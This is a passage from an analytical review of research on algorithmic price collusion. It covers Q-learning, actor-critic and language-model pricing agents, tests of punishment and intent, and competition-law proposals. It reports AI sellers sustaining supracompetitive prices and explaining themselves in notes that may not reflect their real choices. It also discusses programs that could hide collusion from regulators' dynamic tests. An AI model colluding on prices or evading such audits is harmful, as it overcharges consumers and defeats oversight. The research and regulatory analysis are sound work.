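Researchers can also replace the partner with a program that follows a strategy they wrote. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested all 2,048 of their frozen agents against a grim-trigger opponent. They started both sellers at the same high price, because from random prices the opponent would usually have begun punishing at once. Within four periods, 1,577 agents (77 percent) undercut the opponent and triggered permanent punishment. Four of five agents trained under the original stopping rule did the same.

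The researchers take this as a sign that the agents have no working model of their opponent. But a frozen agent could not have recognized this opponent in time, because until someone undercuts it, a grim-trigger seller behaves exactly like one that always prices high. The agents undercut because their Q-tables assigned the highest value to a lower price in that situation, which they may rarely have encountered in training.

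Agents with a real punishment rule can fail this test too. If one grim-trigger agent usually charges 1.78 and another 1.93, each treats the other's price as a deviation, and both end up at the Nash price. The trained agents also start price wars when a rival raises its price. The test therefore shows that most agents do not accept every high price a rival offers, but it does not show that they lacked a way to protect their own.

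Across nine scripted opponents, the agents' average price index was 0.155. It ranged from 0.12 against a seller that always charged the Nash price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. The best response to a constant Nash price is the Nash price itself, with an index of 0. Against a constant monopoly price, the most profitable price is about 1.66, with an index of 0.41. Low prices against these two opponents are therefore not a failure to collude, since an agent can miss a chance to cooperate only when its opponent rewards restraint.

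### Finer price grids

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the collapse to declining exploration, which leaves agents with little experience away from their usual prices. If they are right, adding more prices should weaken coordination, because it spreads the same exploration over more situations. They trained 1,024 pairs at each of several grid sizes, with the same price range and two million periods each time. The table also shows how often an agent updates each Q-value on average, calculated from the size of its Q-table.

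| Number of prices | Q-values per agent | Average updates per Q-value | Price-based collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The index falls as predicted, but the agents with the finest grids may have learned very little. With 200 prices, at least three quarters of an agent's Q-values never change. An index of 0.23 or 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is the best price against a rival that chooses at random. An agent would charge this price if it had learned only from the early, random part of training. The pairs also ended up almost identical, with a standard deviation below 0.003 at 100 and 200 prices, compared with 0.13 at 15 prices.

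Calvano and colleagues trained agents with 100 prices until their policies were stable and found a profit-based index of 0.70. Two sellers who both charge 1.58 score only about 0.37 on that scale, so the difference between price and profit measures cannot explain the gap. Training time probably matters, so the results for fine grids are poor evidence that agents with enough experience would stop coordinating.

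### Choosing a policy for an unknown rival

Random rematching doesn't account for a firm's ability to choose its program and let it keep learning. Luo and colleagues studied the choice of program with 1,000 policies from 500 Q-learning runs. They measured how well each policy did with its training partner and against an opponent that plays a best response to it.

A best-responding opponent provides a stronger test than a randomly chosen agent. It undercuts whenever doing so is profitable, so if it keeps its price high, the policy's reactions must make undercutting unprofitable. Luo and colleagues found Q-learning policies that maintained high prices even against such an opponent. Policies trained with a version of the UCB bandit algorithm also colluded with their training partners, but best-responding opponents could often exploit them. These results distinguish policies that deter undercutting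 from policies whose collusion depends on a particular partner. They don't show how common deterrence is, because the researchers sorted the policies into thirds instead of setting a fixed standard.

In a small example based on the prisoner's dilemma, one agent learned tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last action, while its training partner always cooperated. The partner therefore never triggered retaliation, although the best response to tit-for-tat in that game is to cooperate. When the researchers paired the tit-for-tat agent with a win-stay-lose-shift agent that kept learning, the new partner learned to cooperate unconditionally.

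Luo and colleagues nevertheless report no evidence of credible threats among their trained pairs. But a policy can deter a rival even if punishing is not in the punisher's interest, especially if the policy is frozen and the punisher can't learn to stop.

They then let two firms choose a type of policy and a learning rate, and matched agents that had not trained together. After 10,000 periods, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes, a profit-based index was about 0.70 in one equilibrium and about 0.50 in another, where the firms chose at random among several options. Agents matched with their original training partners scored above 0.80 with little or no further learning. Collusion was weaker when the firms had only 3,000 periods.

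Collusion did not persist at all when one firm had a unit cost of 0.8 and the other a cost of 1. The lower-cost seller chose a less collusive policy because it had more to gain from competing. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit-based index of 0.759 with an even larger cost difference, but they gave both sellers the same learning settings instead of letting them choose.

The high prices in the equal-cost case don't prove that the agents kept a strategy from earlier training, because two agents that started with random policies and learned quickly reached an index of about 0.65. The main experiments also started all agents with optimistic Q-values, and less optimistic ones led to less collusion. Previous training did protect agents from exploitation, since most trained policies could easily exploit the agents that started at random.

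Luo and colleagues also tested GPT5-mini, a small language model, over 50 periods with four possible prices. They gave the model a record of earlier play instead of training it. Without a record, it priced competitively unless the game began at high prices. One version had a record of play against tit-for-tat, and another had a record of play against a Q-learning policy that was hard to exploit. Both earned nearly the monopoly profit against themselves and each other, so their cooperative behavior carried over to a new partner. The version with the tit-for-tat record could also restore cooperation with some opponents after a long period of low prices by repeatedly trying the high price.

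### Algorithms against people

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Tobias Werner matched a frozen Q-learning agent with people. In his market, identical sellers with no costs choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The cheapest seller serves all 60 customers, who will pay up to 4. The competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4.

Werner chose the agent as a careful firm might, by scoring trained agents on how profitable and how close to optimal they were in every situation, not just at their usual prices. The top-scoring agent played win-stay-lose-shift, and so did all 100 of the best-scoring algorithms for two-seller markets. Two such agents from different training runs would cooperate immediately if paired, so Q-learning doesn't always produce conventions that work only between agents trained together. But without this selection, only 5 percent of the two-seller algorithms learned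 exactly this rule, and 34 percent learned some version of it.

In markets with three sellers, 53 percent of the best-scoring algorithms used longer punishments, and 81 percent of those strategies occurred only once. Werner describes them as highly specific to the opponents the algorithms trained with.

The average price was 2.61 when one person faced the algorithm, 2.48 when two people faced each other, and 3.97 when two algorithms did. The difference between the first two figures was not statistically significant. Werner estimates that by the last of three games, 61 percent of people facing the algorithm always cooperated and 10 percent always charged 1. The other 29 percent tried to exploit the algorithm's forgiving strategy by charging 3 when it charged 4, matching its price of 1 during the punishment, and then undercutting it again.

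This exploitation earned less than cooperation. A person who cooperated earned 120 in every round, while one who exploited the algorithm alternated between 180 and 30. With δ = 0.95, cooperating is worth 2,400 and exploiting about 2,138. The algorithm's threat could therefore deter a stranger, although many people did not respond to it in the most profitable way.

When one person faced two algorithms using the same rule, exploiting them earned more than cooperating. Cooperating earned 80 per round, or 1,600 in total, while exploiting earned 180 and 20 in alternate rounds, or about 2,041 in total. Even so, an estimated 48 percent of people cooperated. Werner also tried algorithms with longer punishments, against which cooperating was the best response. Prices were lower than with win-stay-lose-shift, and he suggests that the punishments were too complex for people to understand.

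## Do more capable agents punish, or do they stop colluding?

Nearly all the agents discussed so far store one number for each action in each situation. Pricing software can also run on neural networks or language models, and the two explanations for high prices lead to opposite predictions about such programs. If high prices are mistakes, agents that learn better should discover that undercutting is profitable, and prices should fall. If agents instead keep prices high by punishing undercutting, better learners should find the punishing strategies sooner and use them more reliably.

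But an agent can be better in several ways. It may need less experience, explore more thoroughly, or start with some knowledge of markets, and improving one of these does not necessarily improve the others.

### Stronger algorithms against Q-learners

Abada and colleagues, who found that more exploration makes Q-learning agents compete, also simulated Q-learners against more sophisticated algorithms. Some of these algorithms exploited the Q-learners that had seemed to collude. They argue that better algorithms may, in some situations, solve the problem of seeming collusion rather than worsen it.

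This result fits Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's finding that a best response would earn 17.5 percent more, on average, than a trained agent's own policy. If a stronger program can exploit a Q-learner, the Q-learner's policy doesn't fully protect its high price. But prices won't necessarily fall once both firms upgrade to stronger programs. A program might beat a Q-learner by keeping the Q-learner's price high and undercutting it, and two such programs would have no weak opponent to exploit. Researchers have to train strong programs against each other to learn what they would do.

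### Agents built on neural networks

In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Kevin Frick did this with soft actor-critic. As in Possnig's actor-critic agents, the policy is separate from the value estimates, and here each is a neural network. The policy network takes last period's two prices and outputs the average and spread of a distribution, from which the agent draws its next price.

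These agents use their experience more efficiently than Q-table agents do. Prices are continuous, and an update at one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices. Each agent stores up to 100,000 past experiences and learns from a random batch of 128 of them every period. The agents must keep some randomness in their prices, but they can learn to explore more where they are uncertain and less where one price is clearly best.

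Frick trained 100 pairs in the standard market for 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. If prices change every hour, 50,000 periods still take almost six years. Profits fell toward the Nash level and then rose. The profit-based collusion index ended at about 0.30 on average, ranging from 0.10 to 0.60. An index of 0.30 corresponds to a shared price of about 1.56. Q-learners reach about 0.85, and two sellers that choose at random among the standard market's 15 prices score about 0.50.

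Punishment was also less common than among Q-learners. The usual forced cut was unprofitable in only 36 percent of cases, compared with more than 90 percent for Q-learners. In these cases, the rival cut its price for one period, and the two agents then raised their prices back up together, each matching the other's slightly higher price. Of these cuts, 83 percent were also unprofitable when the agent repeated them for five periods.

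The paper describes the 36 percent as cases in which high prices are mutual best responses, but a one-period test cannot show that. Some of these cuts may also have been unprofitable for reasons unrelated to punishment. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash price, 41 percent of cuts were already unprofitable. A seller charging nearly its most profitable price has little to gain from changing it, whatever its rival does.

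The gains from the profitable price cuts are tiny mostly because Frick's table averages each one over 100 periods, so they don't show that deterrence was nearly perfect. Against a rival that charges 1.56, the best single-period cut is to about 1.51, which raises that period's profit by about 1 percent. Even if the rival never responded, the table would show a gain of only 0.01 percent.

The agents' responses could depend on the size of the price cut. In one pair that Frick mapped in detail, prices could settle at either the Nash price or a point above the monopoly price. They returned to the higher point after a small departure from it, but fell to the Nash price and stayed there after a larger one. Tolerating small cuts and permanently punishing large ones is closer to a textbook strategy than the scattered responses in most Q-learners' tables.

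Another modern algorithm, proximal policy optimization, reached high prices without punishment. It learns only from what its current policy has just done, and it reached an index above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, ten times faster than the punishing strategies emerged. According to a footnote in Frick's paper, it priced high whatever the rival did, which is spurious collusion. Better learning methods therefore don't all lead to the same outcome, even in the same market.

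The results with more sellers partly support both predictions. With three actor-critic agents, the index fell only to about 0.25, and 30 percent of price cuts were unprofitable. With four, punishments took about 100,000 periods to make a sizable share of price cuts unprofitable. Possnig proved that certain actor-critic agents can settle only at an equilibrium, but the proof doesn't resolve the question because it doesn't cover large neural networks with random policies.

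### Two mechanisms in one trading market

The same algorithm can also learn to punish in one market and make mistakes in another. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) showed this with ordinary Q-learning agents that trade an asset instead of setting prices.

In each period, two speculators know the true value of an asset that expires when the period ends. If the asset is worth more than they expect to pay, they buy. Their orders push the price toward the true value, so each speculator's trading reduces the other's profit. Their combined profit is highest when they trade less than they would under competition, just as colluding sellers profit by charging a high price.

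Noise traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of speculators and noise traders. Information-insensitive investors buy more when the price is low, without trying to work out what the asset is worth. The market maker mostly tries to balance purchases and sales when this group is large, and to infer the asset's value from the orders when it is small.

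Each agent sees the previous price, the previous value and the current value, and has 46,500 Q-values. Random exploration alone tries each one about 430 times on average, compared with about 20 in the standard market. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per setting, and the agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle.

When noise is low and there are many information-insensitive investors, the price reveals how much the speculators traded. They can then use a price-trigger strategy, trading cautiously but switching to competitive trading for a while if the price moves too far. Dou and colleagues proved that this strategy cannot be an equilibrium when noise is high, because speculators can then infer little about anyone's trading from the price. The strategy also fails when there are few information-insensitive investors. Speculators must then trade cautiously to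 avoid revealing what they know, so the price again mostly reflects noise.

The agents earned higher profits than they would have under competition in both kinds of market. With many information-insensitive investors and little noise, the profit-based collusion index was about 0.75, and nearly all runs showed price-trigger behavior. As noise increased, the index fell, then rose again as a different mechanism replaced price-trigger behavior.

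Dou and colleagues call the second mechanism over-pruning bias. Suppose a small order always earns 1.00, while a large order earns 1.10 on average, but noise adds or subtracts 30 with equal probability. An agent with δ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.01 starts with correct estimates and places the large order. If the noise is negative, its estimate for the large order falls to 0.80, so it switches to the small order and no longer corrects that estimate. If the noise is positive, the estimate rises to 1.40, and the agent keeps placing large orders until negative noise brings the estimate below 1.00.

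The agent therefore corrects overestimates but not underestimates. Noise affects the profit from large orders most, so agents are especially likely to undervalue large orders. Both speculators end up trading cautiously, although neither would react if the other traded more. The paper attributes this spurious collusion to "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger kind to "artificial intelligence".

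The two mechanisms respond differently to several tests:

| Change | Little noise: price-trigger strategies | Much noise: over-pruning bias |
|---|---|---|
| **A random order moves the price** | No reaction to a tiny shock, but similarly aggressive trading after all larger ones | No reaction |
| **One agent must trade more for a period** | Both trade aggressively in the next period and earn less than usual | The other agent does not react |
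| **More noise** | Collusion index falls | Collusion index rises |
| **Higher discount factor** | Collusion index rises | Hardly any change |

The smallest random order was about 0.25 percent of a speculator's usual order, and the larger ones ranged from 2.5 to 15 percent. The agents ignored the smallest and reacted about equally to the rest, as a trigger strategy requires. When there were few information-insensitive investors and one agent was forced to deviate, the other ignored the deviation even if noise was low, as the theory predicts.

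Dou and colleagues also hid the previous price from the agents in the low-noise market, and the collusion index fell to zero. Hiding the price reduced the number of Q-values from 46,500 to 1,500, so the agents explored each one more thoroughly. The extra exploration could itself have lowered profits, but the agents had already explored heavily. In the standard market, by contrast, Lambin found high prices even among memoryless agents.

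The paper also explains how agents could learn the trigger strategy without reasoning about each other. Against a rival that trades at random, aggressive trading looks best, so the agents first learn to compete. Competition causes large price movements, and the agents learn that they earn little in such periods. After a small price movement, they come to value aggressive trading less because it leads back to these poor periods, and eventually they prefer cautious trading. Aggressive trading still looks best after a large movement, so the punishment is the competitive behavior they learned first. In the paper's checks, small changes in strategy did not increase profits, but the strategies are not fully subgame perfect.

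Better learning could remove the over-pruning bias. A lower learning rate averages out more of the noise, although training then takes longer. But when Dou and colleagues, in an extension, let agents learn which learning rate to use as well as how to trade, the agents sometimes settled on less accurate learning, even though an agent that improved alone could have earned more. If one agent did improve, the others would have to follow, and all of them could lose their extra profits. High profits that depend on mistakes can therefore persist even when better algorithms are available.

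### Language models as sellers

A language model's training text covers pricing, so the model can set sensible prices without long trial and error. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the standard market for 300 periods. In each period, an agent received up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, along with plans and insights it had written earlier. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

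The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One warned against actions that undermine profitability, while the other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the Nash level under both versions, but they were higher with the warning, where profits were close to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues also report high prices with GPT-5.2 set to reason at length, so using a more capable model did not prevent high prices.

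To find out whether fear of retaliation kept prices high, the researchers changed the agents' notes. They returned each run to an early period, erased the agent's insights and replaced its plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the next price by 0.039 on average. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, the price fell by 0.038. They erased the insights in both cases, so that step alone cannot explain the opposite effects. For comparison, the monopoly price is 0.925 above cost.

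The agents' notes therefore affect their prices, and concern about price wars raises those prices. This is evidence about what the agents expect, but it doesn't show that a rival would respond to undercutting with a price war. An agent that never undercuts because it fears a price war can't find out whether one would follow.

Fish and colleagues looked for retaliation by measuring how each agent's price followed its rival's previous price. Under the instructions that produced higher prices, a rival's price cut of 1.00 was followed by a cut of 0.103 in the next period, compared with 0.022 under the other instructions. They interpret this as a steeper scheme of rewards and punishments. But in two-seller markets of this type, a seller that cares only about current profit would respond to the same cut by lowering its price by 0.29 to 0.43. The estimates imply a total response of only about 0.20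 even if the rival's cut were permanent. The agents follow each other's prices, but too weakly for this to be good evidence of punishment.

### Markets with different models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended the experiment to four sellers and four models. The models were each provider's cheapest, with reasoning set as low as possible, so the study compares different models more than different levels of ability. With four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 periods. The table shows markets in which all four sellers used the same model, except for the last column, which covers all of a model's markets, including mixed ones.

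| Model | Average price | Profit-based collusion index | Runs that settled | Periods with "price war" in the agent's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 | 26% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 | 53% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 | 4% |

GPT-5 nano's index is negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that sellers lost most of their customers, not because the sellers competed.

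Lee recorded what happened when one seller first moved at least a cent below another. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude cut their own prices in the next period about half the time. Later, Gemini did so 22 percent of the time and Claude 18 percent. This is weaker evidence than a forced deviation would give, because the initial undercuts could be as small as one cent and were not assigned at random. Still, it suggests that prices stayed high mainly because sellers stopped changing them, not because they punished cuts.

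In a market shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, for example, Gemini's average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's was 1.79, so DeepSeek earned more. Gemini usually didn't respond to being undercut, so the difference lasted.

In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00. Each earned about 0.034 per period, less than half the Nash profit. A single seller could have earned about 0.54, or 16 times as much, by cutting its price to 1.80. Threats cannot explain why sellers would give up that gain for an outcome worse than competition. In their notes, the agents nevertheless described this outcome as a stable, cooperative equilibrium.

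Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets shared by Gemini and Claude had the highest index, 0.92, while markets with all four models had an index of 0.02. Gemini and Claude were not trained together, so their high prices cannot depend on a convention learned that way, as Q-learners' high prices often do. But Gemini always opened at a high price of 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both soon stopped adjusting, so they could reach a high price without a general rule for punishing rivals.

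### What stated reasons add

An agent's stated reasons are useful evidence of how it chooses its actions when researchers change those reasons and observe what the agent does. Fish and colleagues did this because a model's explanation may not reflect how it made its choice. For the same reason, Lee treats the agents' notes only as descriptions.

In the mixed-market study, how often a model mentioned price wars was a poor guide to how much it colluded. DeepSeek wrote about price wars far more often than the other models, yet its own markets had the lowest prices, while Claude rarely mentioned price wars and had the highest collusion index. Adding a concern about price wars can raise prices within one model, but across models, frequent mentions may reflect frequent price cuts. Even in the GPT-4 experiment, only 239 of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

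### Which tests still work?

Researchers can force deviations and rematch agents even when the agents don't use a finite table. A neural network's policy is as easy to freeze as a Q-table. A language model's weights stay fixed during an experiment, but its price history and notes keep changing, so it can still adapt after a forced price cut. Its answers also vary between attempts, so researchers need to repeat the cut many times from the same saved point and compare the results with runs that had no cut.

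Strategy graphs and exact best-response calculations require a complete list of the situations an agent can face. For agents that see only two previous prices, a fine grid can approximate this list. A language model that reads 100 periods of prices and its own notes can face far too many situations to list. Researchers can instead train another program to look for a more profitable plan, as Courthoud did by retraining one agent, but a better plan may still exist even if the program finds none.

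Frick's agents have no discount factor, so researchers cannot test them by varying patience. They could instead remove information about rivals, as Dou and colleagues did. For a language model, they could delete rivals' prices from its record and see whether it still sets high prices. But the model could still detect a rival's price cut from its own lost sales, and if its sales and profit figures were also deleted, it would have little basis for choosing a price.

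## What can these tests establish about intent?

Researchers often describe trained pricing agents as if the agents had a purpose. Courthoud, for example, writes that algorithms can learn grim-trigger strategies "with the intent of sustaining supracompetitive prices". "Intent" can stand for several different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What would count against it |
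|---|---|---|
| **Response:** the agent responds when its rival undercuts it | Force each agent in turn to deviate | The agent keeps its price |
| **Deterrence:** the response makes undercutting unprofitable | Compare the deviator's profit with and without the response, and calculate its best plan | Some undercutting plan pays, or the deviator would have lost money without any response |
| **Origin:** the agents learned the policy because it deters undercutting | Retrain them in a market where punishment cannot deter | They learn the same policy anyway |
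| **Purpose:** the agent represents this effect and acts for its sake | Make the effect certain in advance | The agent acts the same way |
| **Human intent:** a person chose the program in order to get high prices | Documents, instructions, and any tests the firm ran before choosing | Another business reason explains the choice |

The four claims about the agent get harder to establish from top to bottom. The claim about a person doesn't depend on them. For example, a manager who wants high prices can install a program that always charges the monopoly price and neither responds to undercutting by competitors nor deters it.

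In the standard market, tests with forced deviations leave little doubt that most agents respond to deviations. In most pairs, the response deters a one-period price cut, but it usually doesn't deter the best deviation plan. These results describe the trained policies but don't explain why training produced them.

### How the agents came to punish

Agents can learn a policy that deters undercutting even when deterrence played no part in their training. In the simplest version of Bertrand and colleagues' proof, for example, the agents learn a win-stay-lose-shift policy that deters undercutting at δ = 0.95. Deterrence cannot have shaped their training, because neither agent ever undercut the other. Two agents that learned the same rule from hundreds of price wars would have the same finished policy, so only evidence from training can distinguish the two pairs.

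An agent can easily learn restraint from price wars, since its estimate of the low price's value falls each time it undercuts and the rival retaliates. It is less clear that the rival learns to retaliate because retaliation works. After an undercut in the two-price game, a win-stay-lose-shift agent gains 0.214 by pricing low rather than high for one round. That gain consists of 0.105 in extra profit that round and 0.109 from returning to high prices one round sooner. Q-learning credits both parts to the low price.

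The agent doesn't credit its low price with teaching the rival to stop undercutting. If the rival stops, the agent earns more after both high and low prices, so its value estimates for both tend to rise. The agent therefore has no direct way to learn that punishing the rival with a low price changes what the rival learns.

A firm could train many agents and keep those whose punishments best protect their profits. Deterrence would then explain why the firm uses those agents, even if it doesn't explain how any one of them learned to punish. Werner selected a win-stay-lose-shift agent in roughly this way, for its high profits and near-optimal play.

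Researchers could test whether deterrence shaped the training by retraining the agents in a market where punishment is harmless. The agents could still retaliate, but an undercutter would receive the profit it would have earned if its rival had kept its old price. If the agents still learned high prices and cut their prices after an undercut, deterrence could not explain either behavior.

If prices fell, deterrence would be a more likely explanation but not the only one. The change also makes the gain from undercutting easier to discover, so it would help agents that had overlooked that gain. Memoryless agents would provide a check because they cannot follow a punishment rule. If the same change lowered their prices just as much, the fall would not be evidence of punishment.

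Some existing experiments come close to this design. Kasberger and colleagues included payoffs at which win-stay-lose-shift cannot deter defection, and their most thoroughly trained agents rarely cooperated under those payoffs. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* penalizes agents for retaliating. This differs from making retaliation harmless because the penalty also changes the punisher's own incentives. Banerjee (2023), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, examines what strategic pattern neural-network agents have learned and how market institutions might alter it. That work targets the continuation value, the profit an agent can expect after the current period, which is what a threat of punishment affects.

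### Two formal definitions of intention

Purpose is harder to test than origin, but philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions that researchers can apply to a learned policy. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone who acts to bring about an outcome would have less reason to act if the outcome were certain anyway. Suppose an agent takes action a, which affects an outcome X. The agent intends to affect X if

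EU(a) ≤ max over a′ of EU(a′, with X held at the value that a would give it)

Here EU is expected utility, the average payoff according to the agent's own beliefs, and a′ is any alternative action. In words, some other action would be at least as good if the agent could count on X whatever it did.

An action can also serve two ends, each of which is reason enough to take it. If one end were guaranteed whatever the agent did, the agent would still take the action for the other. The definition therefore allows several outcomes to be guaranteed at once. An outcome is intended if it belongs to the smallest set that, once guaranteed, makes some other action at least as good.

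In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2024) extend this approach from single actions to whole policies. They also connect it to behavior, since researchers can make an outcome certain and observe whether the agent adapts. They demonstrate the method on reinforcement learning agents and language models.

Consider two win-stay-lose-shift agents in the two-price game with δ = 0.95, and let the outcome be that the rival prices high in the next round. The table gives the value of each price to an agent that does as well as it can afterward, with the better choice in bold:

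| Situation | Rival reacts as usual | Rival is certain to price high next round |
|---|---|---|
| Both have just priced high | High **6.75**, low 6.67 | High 6.75, low **6.78** |
| The rival has just undercut | High 6.42, low **6.64** | High 6.53, low **6.64** |

When both agents have just priced high, the agent would undercut if the rival were certain to price high in the next round anyway. By this definition, the agent keeps its own price high in order to keep the rival's price high.

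The price cut after an undercut is more ambiguous. The rival is about to price low again, so the low price earns 0.2229 in this round and the high price only 0.1180. The low price is still better even if the rival is certain to return to the high price afterward, so the rival's return, tested alone, does not count as intended. But more profit now and an earlier return to high prices are each sufficient reason for the cut. If both were certain, pricing high would be worth 6.64, the same as pricing low, so the full definition counts both as intended.

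The standard market has the same ambiguity. When one agent's price is forced down to 1.62, its rival usually replies with 1.54, which earns the rival about 0.259. Staying at 1.78 would earn it 0.204, so the rival has a reason to cut its price whether or not the cut restores cooperation.

A punishment that costs the punisher money would be clearer evidence. Suppose the deviator went straight back to a price of 1.78 and the rival responded by charging 1.43. The rival would earn 0.319 instead of the 0.354 it could have earned by charging 1.62. Unless the rival had made a mistake, only an effect on later prices could justify giving up that profit.

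These calculations show what an ideal optimizer would intend if it followed the agent's policy. They don't establish whether the agent itself intends anything, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition depends on the agent's own beliefs about the consequences of its actions. A Q-value combines current and later profit in one number, so a value of 6.67 for the low price could reflect either a rival that retaliates or an outdated estimate. The table has no separate entry for the rival's next price that a researcher could change. On a strict reading, an agent with only a Q-table cannot act in order to affect a rival, because it does not represent that effect.

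Researchers may be able to test for intent in an agent that predicts its rival's next price, because they can overwrite the prediction. For example, they could tell a language model that a contract fixes its rival's price at 1.80 for the next 50 periods. If the model had kept its price high before and then undercut the rival, its earlier restraint was probably meant to keep the rival's price up. Fish and colleagues came close to such a test. They added a sentence about price wars to GPT-4 agents' notes, and the agents raised their prices.

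### Do threats and temptation apply to algorithms?

Den Boer and colleagues think much of this vocabulary is misplaced. They argue that programs do what their programmers wrote, so all algorithmic collusion is "pre-programmed". "Autonomous" and "spontaneous" describe how people perceive a program, not the program itself. Anyone who had carefully studied the equations behind Q-learning could have known that collusive equilibria were possible, whether or not the programmer wanted them.

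They treat even "strategy" as a human interpretation. The word suits Q-learning with a one-period memory, which learns a price for every pair of previous prices, but not Exp3, the alternative they tested, because Exp3 learns no such rule. They would therefore compare programs by the total profit each earns. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say they follow this view when they treat optimality, not threats, as the well-posed question.

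Den Boer and colleagues are right that the code and settings determine which policies an agent can learn, but we can't tell from this which policy a particular training run will produce, or why. With 15 possible prices, even they could not list the equilibria, so a programmer could hardly have foreseen more than the possibility of collusion.

Intention and optimality are also more closely related than this dispute implies. The formal definitions of intention depend on whether another action would be optimal if some outcome were certain, which is as precise a question as what the best response is. A best-response calculation can show that keeping a high price is optimal, but finding out whether the rival's reaction is the reason requires changing that reaction.

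The word "deterrence" can likewise refer only to profits. A policy deters a price cut if the rival's response would make an otherwise profitable cut unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use the word in much this way when they conclude that trained agents deter some deviations but not others. "Temptation" is harder to defend because it suggests a desire that the agent resists, and nothing in a Q-table corresponds to such a desire.

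### Prohibiting programs that punish

Proof that two agents deter each other from undercutting would not normally establish a violation of competition law. Carissimo (2025) explains in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* that sustaining high prices through rewards and punishments is not generally unlawful. In the United States, a violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. According to Hartline and colleagues, courts look for overt communication partly because they cannot read sellers' minds. Courts also lack a good remedy. In a 1988 case, Judge Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set its prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions.

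Harrington proposes prohibiting pricing programs with properties that support collusion, such as rewarding a rival's high prices and punishing its low ones. Investigators can examine a program directly, which they cannot do with a manager's mind, so they need not rely on communication as indirect evidence of a strategy. An authority could look for these properties in the source code or through dynamic testing, which means feeding the program simulated market data and recording its prices.

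Under such a law, an authority would have to show what the program does, but not what the agent or its owner intended. The proposal suits learning agents well because their behavior is much easier to test than their purpose.

Hartline and colleagues raise practical objections to both kinds of inspection. Reading source code requires costly experts and could expose trade secrets, and the code of a neural network reveals little about its behavior. Dynamic testing can cover only a tiny share of the inputs a program might receive, and real markets may differ from the simulated ones. A firm could also hide collusive behavior from the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions.

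In experiments, many trained agents behave differently with a new partner, so the result of a dynamic test also depends on the opponent the authority supplies. Courthoud's self-punishing agents would have complied with a ban on responding to rivals' past prices. A broad ban on price cuts after a rival's cut would prohibit ordinary competition, because a lower price is often the most profitable reply.

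Prices might not become competitive even if a future law banned algorithms that use threats, and sellers obeyed it and optimized well. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show this with the example of a seller that ignores its rival's prices.

### Do matched programs point to an agreement?

In the standard simulations, both sellers start at the same time with the same algorithm, learning settings and available prices. In the published version of their paper, den Boer and colleagues argue that so much synchronization "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement". The usual starting Q-values also depend on the full table of profits, which real firms would not know before entering the market. A firm acting alone has little reason to choose Q-learning if a rival could do better with Exp3, but it might choose it if it knew that its rival would too.

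Matched programs at real firms would be circumstantial, but often weak, evidence of human intent, because the firms may have bought the same software and kept its default settings. In the simulations, the researchers chose the matching settings, so the match is not evidence of how firms behave.

Firms don't always need identical learning settings to reach high prices. Den Boer and colleagues expect similar outcomes if each firm chooses its own learning and exploration rates within natural bounds, though they are less sure about firms that start at different times. In Douglas and colleagues' work, sellers using bandit algorithms often reached the high price even when their exploration settings differed.

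A program's design may reveal more about its makers' intent. It is easy to write a program that earns high profits against a copy of itself, since it need only charge the monopoly price. But a firm that doesn't know its rival's program needs one that also performs well against competitive sellers. Den Boer and colleagues expect such a program to need three parts: one that finds a collusive price, one that competes, and one that decides between them. They cite two papers from 2020 and 2022 that construct such programs, and advise competition authorities to learn to recognize these structures in code. A component written to test whether a rival will collude would be much better evidence of human intent than a price war.

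### The case that existing law is enough

*The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) argues that the Sherman Act already covers tacit collusion by algorithms. It starts with two reasons courts tolerate tacit collusion between people. Parallel prices are ambiguous evidence of collusion, because firms may be responding independently to the same market conditions. The available remedies, such as price regulation by judges or limits on publishing prices, would also do more harm than good.

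Sethi argues that investigators can test a pricing program for collusive behavior, and that a court can order a firm to avoid that behavior without setting prices or banning useful software. On this theory, choosing a collusive program when it could have been avoided turns lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful "tacit agreement", even if the firms don't share an intent to collude.

Sethi proposes a separate test for each of three scenarios, which come from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke:

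| Scenario | How prices rise | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable Agent** | Programmers write collusive rules into separate programs | Experts inspect the code for those rules |
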